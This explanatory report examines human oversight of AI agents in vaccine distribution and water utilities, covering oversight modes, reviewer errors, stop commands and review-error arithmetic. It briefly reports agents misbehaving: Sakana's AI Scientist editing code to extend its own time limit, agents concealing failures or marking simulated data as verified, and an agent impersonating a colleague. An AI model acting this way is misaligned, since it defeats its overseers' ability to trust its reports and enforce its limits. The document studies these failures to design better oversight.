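# Human-in-the-loop oversight of automated agents in environmental and public-health decisions

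## What is human-in-the-loop oversight, and how does it differ from autonomous operation?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, software recommends an action and a person must approve it before it takes effect. This person, called the reviewer, can approve, change or reject the recommendation, and changing or rejecting it is called an override. In autonomous operation, the system decides and acts without anyone approving or watching each decision. In human-on-the-loop operation, which falls between the two, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. Water authorities, health departments and environmental regulators have to decide how much approval to require, because automated systems now recommend or take actions such as closing flood barriers, sending alarms, choosing sites for inspection, digging up pipes and shipping medicines.

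Many writers use the phrase more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human-in-the-loop" to any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace this loose usage to separate traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply responses from which the model could learn. The strict sense, in which nothing happens without approval, is closest to the weapons tradition and is the one that matters for a flood barrier.

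"Human oversight" is broader still. The definition in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls for at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Someone who only watches a screen and has a stop button could meet that definition, so a promise of "human oversight" leaves open whether approval comes before the action. (Statutes have definitions of their own.)

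### Agents and their four jobs

An agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, or by recommending them to a person. No standard definition exists. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Both descriptions fit recent products built on large language models, which are programs, trained on text, that can draft a plan and then operate other software to carry it out. Older agents follow fixed rules. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, focuses on the newer kind but recognizes the rule-following kind as agents too. With either kind,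 a reviewer faces much the same problem of deciding whether to let a machine's answer stand.

An imaginary health department will serve as the example from here on. It supplies forty clinics from one cold store, and every Thursday at six in the morning a van leaves with 10,000 doses of measles vaccine. An agent proposes how many doses each clinic receives. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work of this kind into four jobs, which the vaccine agent would do as follows:

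- **Gathering information.** The agent collects stock counts from the clinics' refrigerators, appointment bookings and reports of measles cases.
- **Analysing it.** The agent estimates how many doses each clinic will use in the coming week, and where the disease is spreading.
- **Choosing an action.** The agent settles on an allocation, say 400 doses for one clinic and 150 for another.
- **Carrying it out.** The agent sends the packing list to the warehouse and books the van.

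The department can automate each job to a different degree. Software might do all the gathering and analysing while a pharmacist decides the allocation. Or a pharmacist might work out the numbers by hand and use software only to transmit the order. Human-in-the-loop oversight, in the strict sense, places a person specifically between choosing an action and carrying it out.

In that position, the pharmacist sees "Clinic 31: 50 doses" only after the agent has decided which data to use and what they mean. Suppose the sensor in Clinic 31's refrigerator died on Monday and its last reading showed a full shelf. The figure of 50 would then be reasonable given that reading, but the premise would be false, and the number itself would not look odd. The EDPS notes that a recommendation often reflects a series of intermediate steps and decisions the system has already made, so a human signature at the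 end does not mean that people made every decision along the way.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of how people supervise AI agents, draws a related distinction between delegating action and delegating discretion. A department delegates action when it lets software book the van, and it delegates discretion as well when it lets the software work out what a fair allocation would be and by what method. Checking delegated discretion takes more than confirming that the van went to the right address.

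### Levels of automation

The idea that automation comes in degrees dates back to at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank studied remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Full autonomy was out of reach for these vehicles, so the practical compromise was to let a computer control them for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitored them and occasionally took over. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels for dividing the work, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer acting by itself without having to tell the person. Two adjacent levels near the middle look similar, but at the lower one the computer acts if the person approves, and at the higher one it acts unless the person stops it in time.

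Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single scale with a level for each of the four jobs. A system can then be highly automated in its analysis and barely automated in its actions, as many forecasting tools are. They also observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The pharmacist who used to calculate forty allocations now checks forty that an automated system calculated, and someone who is good at calculating allocations may not be good at checking them.

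Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a crude one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. So even if the software improves, the department still has to decide whether a person should approve the shipment, and the quality of the software is one of several considerations.

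Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's agents by risk, adopts these levels and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank. "Approver" is the second-highest level of autonomy, because the agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations and otherwise proceeds. IMDA has a separate category for cases where a person reviews and approves every action. A supplier who promises "human approval" could mean either, and for the vaccine agent the difference might be forty approvals a week or none.

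### Four modes of operation

In practice, the levels reduce to four modes, which differ in who acts if the person does nothing, how long the person has to respond, and what the department can still undo. Suppose the agent finishes its plan at noon on Wednesday, eighteen hours before the van leaves, with the mistake about Clinic 31 in it. The plan allots the clinic 50 doses, but it needs 400 because there is measles in the district.

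**Approval before action** is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense. Nothing ships unless the pharmacist approves the plan. The software sets no deadline, but the pharmacist must approve the plan early enough for the warehouse to finish packing before the van leaves early Thursday morning. Before approval, the plan is only a file, and the pharmacist can change any line of it without consequence.

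What the agent does by default when nobody responds deserves more thought than it usually gets. A sample agent in the software company Temporal's documentation for programmers pauses risky actions for human approval and cancels them if approval does not arrive within the time limit. Cancelling is reasonable for many office tasks, but for the vaccine agent it means that forty clinics receive nothing because one pharmacist was ill. The department could choose a different fallback, such as repeating last week's quantities, but then a shipment would go out without approval and the system would no longer be strictly human-in-the-loop.

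**Supervised action with a veto** is the human-on-the-loop mode. The agent announces its plan at noon and releases it to the warehouse at four o'clock unless the pharmacist objects. The pharmacist has those four hours to cancel the plan completely, even if a clinic visit takes up part of them. After four, the warehouse can still unpack boxes, and the driver can still turn round with doses that have stayed cold. On a quiet day, with an attentive pharmacist, this mode gives the same result as the previous one, approval. If the pharmacist is absent, the van leaves with 50 doses for Clinic 31, whereas under approval it would stay in the yard.

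Some systems act immediately. If a flood gate begins to close as soon as the controller gives the command, the operator can intervene only while the gate is moving.

**Autonomous action within fixed limits** moves the person's work to an earlier date. The department decides in advance that no clinic may receive fewer than 100 doses or more than 800. A plan within those limits ships at once, while a plan outside them waits for the pharmacist, so human-in-the-loop review remains only for the exceptions. Nobody reviews an ordinary shipment before it leaves, because the judgement was made when somebody chose the limits. Passi and Singh call this kind of advance work "steering", which includes limits on what an agent may access or spend and rules about when it must ask. The minimum of 100 happens to stop the mistake about Clinic 31, but a plan for 120 doses would have passed, and the department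 could only have corrected it by sending a second van later in the week.

**After-the-fact audit** means that people check all decisions, or a sample, after they take effect. The agent acts by default and its decisions stand unless an auditor, who may have weeks to check them, finds fault. The auditor cannot recall the shipment, because nurses have already given some of the doses and thrown away what remained in opened vials. The department can still replace the dead sensor, send Clinic 31 a supplement and correct the agent before next Thursday. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because it is the last point at which a person can step in before harm occurs. However, an auditor can see how many doses each clinic used, which no reviewer could have known on Wednesday.

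A department can combine the modes. It could require approval for shipments to any clinic in an outbreak area, let other shipments go out within limits without approval, and audit a sample of all shipments at the end of the month.

A system can also operate in a different mode from its official one. If the pharmacist clicks "approve" on all forty lines in ten seconds, mainly because the software produced them, the process is equivalent to an automated one under the EDPS's analysis. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS concludes that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were running autonomously and design its safeguards accordingly. Whether human approval involves a real review depends on what the reviewer knows, what they can see, and what they have the power and time to do.

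### Why these decisions are hard to review

Much of the writing about agents focuses on office tasks, where someone asks for a report or a flight booking and gets it within the hour. A mistake such as a wrong date on the ticket is easy to spot. Environmental and public-health decisions differ in several ways, most of which make the reviewer's job harder.

The outcomes of these decisions become clear late, if at all. If Clinic 31 runs short, the consequence may be a cluster of measles cases weeks later, which a school holiday or any of a dozen other causes could explain equally well. Often there is no outcome to observe. A regulator who skips a factory does not find out what inspectors would have found there, and a city that leaves a water pipe in the ground does not learn what it was made of. When a health agency warns people off a beach and nobody falls ill, the warning may have worked or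 may have been unnecessary. Reviewers therefore get little of the feedback from which people normally learn when to trust their own judgement, and their managers have trouble telling good reviewers from bad ones.

In environmental and public-health decisions, the harm also falls on others rather than on the agent's user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. The user of a consumer product usually lives with the result, but the pharmacist does not. A bad allocation harms families in another district who never saw the plan and may not know that one existed, and a bad discharge permit or dam release may harm fish. Complaints are an easy way to detect errors in most services, but here they come slowly or not at all.

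IMDA lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine risk, and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible steps. This is hard to fault as a rule for databases and payments. In public health and environmental decisions, however, delay also does harm, which can be just as permanent, so waiting for approval is cautious only when the delay does little harm. Temporal advertises that its workflows can wait for a person for hours, days or indefinitely while consuming no computing resources, but a storm tide keeps rising during that wait, and a measles vaccine dose given on Tuesday is too late to help a child exposed on Friday.

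### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A reviewer can fail in two opposite ways. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, separates errors of commission, in which people accept an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice a problem because the automation did not signal it. The pharmacist who approves 50 doses for Clinic 31 with that morning's outbreak bulletin open on the desk commits an error of commission. If the agent is supposed to flag broken sensors but did not flag this one, and the pharmacist therefore never thought to ask, that is an error of omission. An approval step is better suited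 to stopping errors of commission than errors of omission, because it gives the reviewer a recommendation to question but no prompt about what the recommendation leaves out.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a pharmacist who remembers last month's bad forecast might go back to sending every clinic 250 doses, even though the machine's plan was right for most of them. The FAA chapter describes a similar problem, "disuse", in which people ignore automation or turn it off. One cause it gives is that people stop believing alarms when most of them are false. Designers who set an alarm to miss nothing therefore risk people ignoring it.

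Two rates measure these failures separately. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes into wrong decisions. Suppose 4 of the agent's 40 allocations are wrong. A pharmacist who approves everything has a rate of zero on both measures. A more sceptical colleague who corrects 3 of the 4 wrong allocations but makes 9 of the 36 correct ones wrong has a catch rate of 75 per cent and a false override rate of 25 per cent. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and algorithm aversion raises the false override rate.

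To guard against automation bias, IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. The override rate is the easiest figure for organisations to collect, but a low rate could mean either that the reviewer has stopped looking or that the agent is nearly always right. To tell which, somebody has to establish independently which recommendations were wrong. For a factory that was skipped or a pipe that was left in the ground, that means sending people out to look.

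## What does a reviewer need in order to catch an agent's error?

To catch the mistake about Clinic 31, the pharmacist has to know how the agent tends to go wrong, see what it did this time, have the power to change the result, and act before the van leaves. Passi and Singh call these four conditions knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, since a reviewer who can't tell when something is wrong won't know when to press pause. In the systems they examined, builders had concentrated on intervention, and to some extent on control, at the expense of knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done.

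### Four ways to miss the same mistake

When a refrigerator sensor stops reporting, the vaccine agent keeps treating its last reading as current. A pharmacist who doesn't know this could see the evidence of an error without recognizing it. The screen might show "Clinic 31: shelf full, Monday 03:10", and the pharmacist would dismiss the timestamp as a formality and approve the 50 doses.

Now suppose the pharmacist knows about silent sensors, but the screen shows only each clinic's name and a number of doses. Any of the forty sensors could be dead, and phoning every clinic would take the whole afternoon. Without observation, the pharmacist can't tell which clinic to check.

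If the screen also shows the time of each reading, the pharmacist can spot the problem and decide to send 400 doses, but must also be able to change the plan. Some software accepts only a yes or a no to the whole plan, so correcting Clinic 31's delivery would mean holding back thirty-nine others. Other software might let the pharmacist enter 400, but then the agent recalculates at midnight from the same dead sensor and changes the order back to 50.

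The reviewer may also have too little time to intervene. If the agent finishes its plan at 5:40 on Thursday morning instead of noon on Wednesday, the pharmacist has only twenty minutes to notice the reading, find someone who can look in the refrigerator before the clinic opens at eight, and get the warehouse to repack the boxes.

The department's records would look much the same afterwards in each case, showing a plan, an approval and a clinic that ran out of vaccine. Someone would have to ask the pharmacist what happened before choosing between training, a better screen, editing rights and an earlier deadline.

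### Independent evidence

A pharmacist who meets all four conditions can still miss an error if everything on the screen comes from the agent. The pharmacist can check only that the figure of 50 doses is consistent with a full shelf. Someone has to open the refrigerator to find out that the reading is out of date.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". They cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures. Passi and Singh likewise warn against treating an agent's later explanation of its actions as an audit, because the explanation can be fluent and wrong.

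Evidence is independent to the extent that it would look different if the agent were wrong. A nurse's count of the vials is independent in this sense, but a second dashboard that draws on the same failed sensor is not, nor is a second agent that reads the same data.

An agent's own log often contains the evidence that would expose its error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents that were answering questions or writing software. In 68 of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the contradiction, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was verification noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

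Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have caught 74 per cent of the failures. That figure is a judgement about what the logs contain, since nobody reran the agents with such a judge in place. A language model did the classifying, and its results were not compared with those of human readers. Because every run in the sample failed, the study also cannot show how often contradictions appear in successful runs, where a reviewer would have to investigate those false alarms too. Still, the study suggests that the approval screen should include raw evidence alongside the agent's summary. The vaccine agent's log, for example, probably contains a line recording that Clinic 31's sensor did not respond.

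### Why an agent is harder to review than a score

Many older decision aids give the reviewer a single number. For example, a program might score each clinic's risk of running out of vaccine from 0 to 100. The score can be wrong, but the pharmacist has only one output per clinic to judge and after a few months knows roughly what a 70 means. A language-model agent instead takes a series of steps, and an error in any of them may not be visible in the final answer.

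Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The department's goal is for every clinic to have enough vaccine for the week. When planning, the agent might interpret "enough" as last year's average use, which is too little during an outbreak. Then, at the step "check the stock in each refrigerator", it gets no answer from Clinic 31 and uses Monday's reading instead. A pharmacist who reads the plan carefully could catch the first mistake but not the second, because the plan doesn't show the substitution.

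An agent can also get around a limit that its user set. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, it capped the time each experiment could take. Some experiments ran over, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who looked only at the results would not have known that the limit had changed.

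A reviewer could find such things in the full log, but few people have time to read it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents from Microsoft, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it all to check the two city names would take about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

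A reviewer who reads only the end of the log can miss the original error, because errors tend to start early. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Read alone, any of those reports would have looked normal to a reviewer.

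Errors that start early are also hard to remove. A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the agents changed their next step but kept the faulty information that had caused the problem. A pharmacist who rejects the 50 doses and tells the agent to try again might therefore get a plan for 60. To prevent this, the pharmacist has to correct the stock reading.

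### Agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh watched these problems arise in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well agents do ordinary scientific work. In one task, the agent had data on how fruit flies moved as a light switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file, the numbers fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers at first counted the run as a success.

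When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a bad answer. The vaccine agent could make a similar error by applying one clinic's demand to a whole district. In a quiet week the totals would be about right, and checking them would make the department more confident in a method that fails in an outbreak.

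Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, Ryo, checked this using a plot with one line for the left legs and one for the right. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. Passi and Singh present this as a good example of monitoring because it directs attention to a signal that an expert can read in seconds.

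However, the plot could not reveal one mistake. The programming languages Python and MATLAB count from zero and one, respectively, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate afterward, and the code runs without errors. A quick check like this is useful as long as the reviewer remembers which errors it can detect.

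The laboratory's staff also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A sparse prompt left the agent to fill in the method, which exposed its assumptions. A detailed prompt gave the reviewer a standard to check against, but one researcher worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that people had done the hard part before the agent began. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt and cost more to run with the detailed one. A health department faces the same trade-off when it writes "ignore stock readings more than twelve hours old" into its instructions. That rule prevents the mistake about Clinic 31, but only if somebody foresees that a sensor could stop reporting.

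These are a few cases from one laboratory, so they can't be used to estimate error rates. The researchers also examined the agents' work after it was finished, under less time pressure than a reviewer who must decide while a van is waiting.

### How well people find agents' errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how often people noticed an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies at a large technology company, each with twelve employees who were familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

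In the opening study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at a pizza order, 5 of 10 at a list of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 at a comparison of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The participant with the wrong pizza order read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart was open in the browser and held only two.

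The researchers then gave people finished tasks and tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants correctly judged only 39 per cent of the wrong answers. The figure was 52 per cent with a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. Each format had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative than these figures. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible process without showing what happened at each step.

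In the last study, twelve new participants used both the ordinary display and an improved checklist that linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. They had about five minutes per answer, and half the answers were wrong. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display. With the checklist they found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and rejected no right answers, compared with two under the ordinary display. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this confidence came from the green ticks beside the requirements, which appeared wherever the agent had recorded success, even if the agent was mistaken.

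Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, and the agent ran on GPT-5, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. But the participants had favourable conditions, because they could search the web freely and checking the answers was their only job.

People who use agents for a living have less time for each check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could access and working out a plan with it, and they rarely watched it work. One developer who tried to redirect an agent midway could not correct it, and found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

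When reviewing finished code, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well themselves.

One developer also gave the same instructions to two agents and felt surer when their answers agreed. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, but they did not measure how many errors slipped through. A pharmacist could read the agent's plan, confirm that the forty allocations add up to 10,000, skim the list for strange numbers and defer to the agent about an unfamiliar district, and the error in Clinic 31's allocation of 50 doses would still go unnoticed.

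Some developers were stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. This takes a lot of work, particularly because an agent fixing one problem may change other things too, and the reviewer then has to start the review again.

### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who would check one request properly may not check the fiftieth. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code, an agent for writing software, originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

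Most of the requests are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be the right decision. A test using commands known to be dangerous is a better measure of attention. The blog Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that screens commands blocked 89 per cent of the same set, and its performance did not decline over the session. Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing most permission requests with this model, so it had an interest in the result. The catch rates also do not show how many harmless commands the testers and the model would have stopped.

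Users were much choosier about plans and rejected 39 per cent of them. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests by reflex, but some rejections may reflect taste rather than errors. Either way, reviewing the plan addresses only part of the goal-plan-execution gap. Asking the pharmacist to approve one plan is probably better than asking for forty separate approvals, but the screen would have to highlight where the agent departed from the plan, as happened with Clinic 31's stock.

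Other usage figures show people stepping in less often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that average human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so at least part of the decline seems to reflect better work by the agent.

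The study reports how long agents run but not how many steps they take. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study, the median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Cursor, which makes a competing tool, reports that with its automatic screening, users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats.

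All of this comes from companies that sell coding agents. Programmers have an advantage over most reviewers in public health because broken code often fails within minutes, while a pharmacist who gets used to clicking "approve" might not learn of a mistake for weeks.

### Agents at a water utility

Water utilities have started to use agents, though the documented uses are mostly office work. *DC Water adds agents to its roster* (American Water Works Association, 2026) describes one used by personnel staff at the utility that serves Washington, DC. Staff used to pull lists of people to contact from spreadsheets and track the replies by hand. The agent now does this from start to finish, and a mistake may mean that someone misses an email. The utility reports that nearly 70 per cent of employees use AI tools, including agents, for repetitive administrative or summary tasks.

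Proposals go much further. A guest column in the trade publication Water Online (2026) contrasts an assistant that takes notes with a "digital operator that turns valves". Suppliers are already advertising controls for such systems. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, Xylem Vue describes agents that coordinate business systems and define which critical decisions require human validation. The vendor's description offers no evidence that the product helps operators catch errors. It also raises the question of who should list the critical decisions. The consultancy West Yost warns of a "governance vacuum" in the United States, where vendors are marketing to utilities while the rules for AI in critical infrastructure remain patchy.

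Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, wants certified operators, the people licensed to run treatment plants, to supervise automation and question its outputs. A utility has to turn that principle into a list of actions. For an imaginary utility with one treatment plant and an agent that can reach both the office software and the plant controls, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Does a certified operator approve it first? | Reason |
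|---|---|---|
| Summarise last night's readings | No | Nothing in the network changes |
| Send a crew to inspect a noisy pump | No, up to a weekly limit | The likely cost of an error is a wasted trip |
| Move pumping to hours when electricity is cheap | Only if reservoir levels would leave the range the operator has set | The range keeps enough water in reserve |
| Change the chlorine dose | Yes | Customers may drink the water before anyone notices a mistake |
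| Close a valve on a large main | Yes | Homes, hospitals and fire hydrants could lose pressure |
| Silence an alarm or change its threshold | Yes | The operator needs the alarm to catch the next error |

The last row matters because an agent that can adjust its own alarm thresholds can remove evidence of its errors, much as Sakana AI's system tried to extend its own time limit. The row is easy to overlook because changing a threshold does nothing to the water.

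Suppose that at 1:30 a.m. the agent proposes a lower chlorine dose because the analyser at the plant's outlet reads 1.5 milligrams per litre and the target is 1.0. The analyser has drifted and the true level is 1.0, so the cut would lower it to 0.5. A box with only the words "Reduce chlorine dose? Yes/No" would give the operator almost no information that could reveal the error.

A useful screen would show the current and proposed doses, when the change takes effect and how soon the water reaches the first customers. Next to the reading of 1.5, it would show the time of the measurement and the date the analyser was last calibrated. It would also show a measurement that does not depend on that analyser, or a note that there is none. The operator could then take a sample by hand and test it in a few minutes.

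The screen should also list what the agent assumed and what it looked for but could not find. Participants in the checklist studies particularly valued this information, because a tidy summary usually leaves it out. In the opening study, several people supervising the agent wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when it asked for approval. The chlorine operator needs the same freedom to choose a smaller cut or wait for the sample. The operator should also see what else an approval would trigger and what the agent will do if nobody answers. The full log can stay one click away. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act.

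### Stopping an agent and everything it has started

Suppose the operator approves the lower dose, then gets the hand sample result at ten to two and presses "stop". The screen changes to "cancelled", but two tasks can continue because they don't need the agent to be running. The agent has already placed the dose change in the plant's control system, which will apply it at two o'clock. It has also delegated flushing some pipes to a second agent, which is still sending instructions to a crew.

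This is a familiar fault in software. As AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) explains, clicking "cancel" usually updates the display at once, while delegated agents, background commands and pending database changes carry on out of sight. The newsletter recommends a shutdown in five steps, which it credits to the researchers Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti. At the water utility, it might go as follows:

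1. Withdraw permission from the whole family of tasks, so that none of them can start anything new.
2. Cancel the main agent.
3. Cancel the agents and tasks to which it has delegated work.
4. Make the control system refuse any late command that belongs to the cancelled job.
5. Collect evidence that each task has ended.

The fourth step would stop the dose change at two o'clock even if nobody remembered it was waiting. It need not slow the system much, because SoundGate, a monitor that runs outside the agent and blocks late changes this way, adds about a millisecond to each change.

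Gleb Tsipursky argues in a November 2026 guest column for Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, that a utility's command to stop an AI agent must reach every task the agent has pending. Charlotte Water, a utility in North Carolina, had responded to its employees' worries about AI by involving them in a framework for its use, and Tsipursky wants the framework's next test to be operational. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) makes a similar argument about telecommunications networks and adds that operators should cap what an agent can do before a human signs off. Both columns are proposals, and neither shows that a utility has such a command in service.

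Stopping an agent is more complicated in a physical plant than in office software because the chlorine pump must keep running. If the pump stopped too, the safeguard would cause the harm the operator was trying to prevent. The command should stop the agent from giving orders and leave the equipment running under its ordinary controls, at settings the operator can see. Stopping the agent also does not undo what it has already done. If the operator had pressed the button at five past two, the lower dose would already have been in effect, and someone would have had to raise it again, just as someone would have had to restore the account that the other agent renamed "Alex Turner".

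The utility can test all this on a quiet day. Staff could give the agent a harmless job with a delayed step and a delegated one, such as changing the speed of a spare pump in ten minutes, and then press "stop". Once the ten minutes are up, someone should go to the pump and check whether its speed changed.

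## When does a review step reduce errors overall?

A reviewer removes some errors and adds others. The pharmacist who corrects Clinic 31's allocation may also cut a correct delivery to Clinic 12 because the number looked high. Review leaves the department with fewer wrong shipments only if the reviewer corrects more of them than they introduce, which depends on how often the agent is wrong and on the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate.

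### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations that the reviewer missed plus the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is simply e. Review therefore lowers it only if

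c × e > f × (1 − e)

A review step reduces errors overall only if the reviewer corrects more recommendations than he or she spoils. The two numbers are equal at the break-even error rate, e = f / (c + f).

Suppose the pharmacist catches 60 per cent of wrong allocations and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. (These figures are illustrative, as are all the others for the vaccine agent in this section.) In 25 weeks the agent makes 1,000 allocations, with these results:

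| Agent's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 (8.5%) |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 (5.7%) |

Review reduces total errors only when the agent's error rate is above 7.7 per cent. The pharmacist is equally skilled in both rows, but the better agent makes only 20 wrong allocations, leaving 980 right ones that the pharmacist might wrongly override. Even a pharmacist who caught all 20 would leave 49 errors from false overrides. For review to help at a 2 per cent error rate and the same catch rate, the false override rate would have to be below about 1.2 per cent.

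Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for software in which one language-model call revises the answer of another. When the original answers are 75 per cent accurate, the second call must fix wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95 per cent accuracy, it must fix them at more than 19 times that rate. In one test on 500 arithmetic problems, the model Llama 3.2 answered again after seeing worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35 to 85 per cent.

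Comparing error rates before and after review doesn't reveal c or f. In Reitich's example, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 problems right before it checked its own work and 183 afterwards. It may have fixed nothing and spoiled 8 right answers, or fixed all 9 wrong answers and spoiled 17. To measure c and f, a department has to keep the agent's original recommendation with the final decision and establish which was right.

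A reviewer can catch many errors without improving overall accuracy. In tests reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a language model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. These false rejections would have done more harm if the model that revised the answers had not ignored 83 per cent of them. A warehouse would normally carry out a pharmacist's override, so mistaken overrides are less likely to be filtered out in this way.

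### When one kind of error costs more

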